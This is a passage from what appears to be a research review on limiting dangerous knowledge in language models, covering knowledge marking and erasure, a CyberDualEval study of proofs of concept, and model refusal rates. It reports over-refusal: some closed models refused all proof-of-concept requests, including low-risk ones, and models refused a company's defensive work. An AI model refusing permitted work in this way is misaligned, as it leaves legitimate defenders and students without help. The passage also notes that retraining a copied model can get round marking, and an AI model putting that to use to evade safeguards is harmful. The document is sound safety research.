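Marking preserved more of the benign knowledge than the other two methods, but the marked model still refused nearly a third of ordinary virology questions, which a student or doctor would notice. The erased model refused none of them but gave more wrong answers. Its wrong answers could also be dangerous, because 13.8% of its replies to hazardous questions contained usable details, compared with 6.9% for the marked model.

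How much ordinary skill is lost depends on the model. In multiple-choice tests of biology and general subjects, the 14-billion-parameter model kept 93% of its original score. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept only 78%, and it still answered 30% of the hazardous questions correctly.

When Lee and colleagues varied how many of the hazardous answers in training were correct, the models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing benign ones. The correlation was moderate (0.54), but it suggests that erasing hazardous knowledge can make a model's refusals less precise.

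Marking leaves the knowledge in the model, so it protects only models that a company runs on its own servers. Someone with a copy of the parameters could supply the token or retrain the model. Filtering works better for models with public parameters, though a determined attacker could train them for longer than O'Brien and colleagues did.

### How far do attack and defence overlap?

Removing knowledge works best when few benign tasks need it, which is often not true in software security. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) used 430 tasks based on vulnerable software to measure the overlap between benign and harmful uses. For each task, they asked models to explain a flaw, write a proof of concept, and write an exploit. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real, such as an input that crashes the program. Defenders use proofs of concept to confirm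 flaws and check that repairs work.

Three security experts rated how much each proof of concept would help an attacker. A level 1 proof of concept only shows that the flaw can be reached, while a level 4 one already does the harm or needs only trivial changes to do it. The experts rated 273 of the 430 proofs of concept (63%) at level 3 or 4, so a request that is routine for a defender would often give an attacker most of what they need. The share might be lower for flaws in general, because many of the tasks came from collections of flaws that people already knew how to exploit.

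To check the ratings, the researchers had two models write exploits with and without a working proof of concept.

| Model | Level 3, without and with | Level 4, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 → 17 of 24 | 15 → 26 of 27 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 → 18 of 24 | 21 → 26 of 27 |

The demonstrations clearly helped, especially at level 4, but even experts found it hard to say exactly how dangerous each one was. Two experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a demonstration belonged in the lower two levels or the upper two.

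The limits that companies place on their models are cruder than these ratings. Five of the seven closed models tested, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refused every request for a proof of concept, even the 157 less dangerous ones. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the less dangerous requests but only 76% of the more dangerous ones. The three models with public parameters almost never refused, and they succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once per task, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

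Limits on access can hinder defenders more than attackers, who can turn to a public model. After the attack on Hugging Face, leading models refused to help the company with important defensive work, so it used public ones. Checking users' identities and giving known defenders fuller access would address this problem better than a stricter filter for everyone.

An investigator should also be careful about treating these refusals as evidence of a model's disposition. Filters outside the model, or automatic switches to a different model, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Without them, the original model might have complied. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced a working proof of concept or exploit before the refusal.
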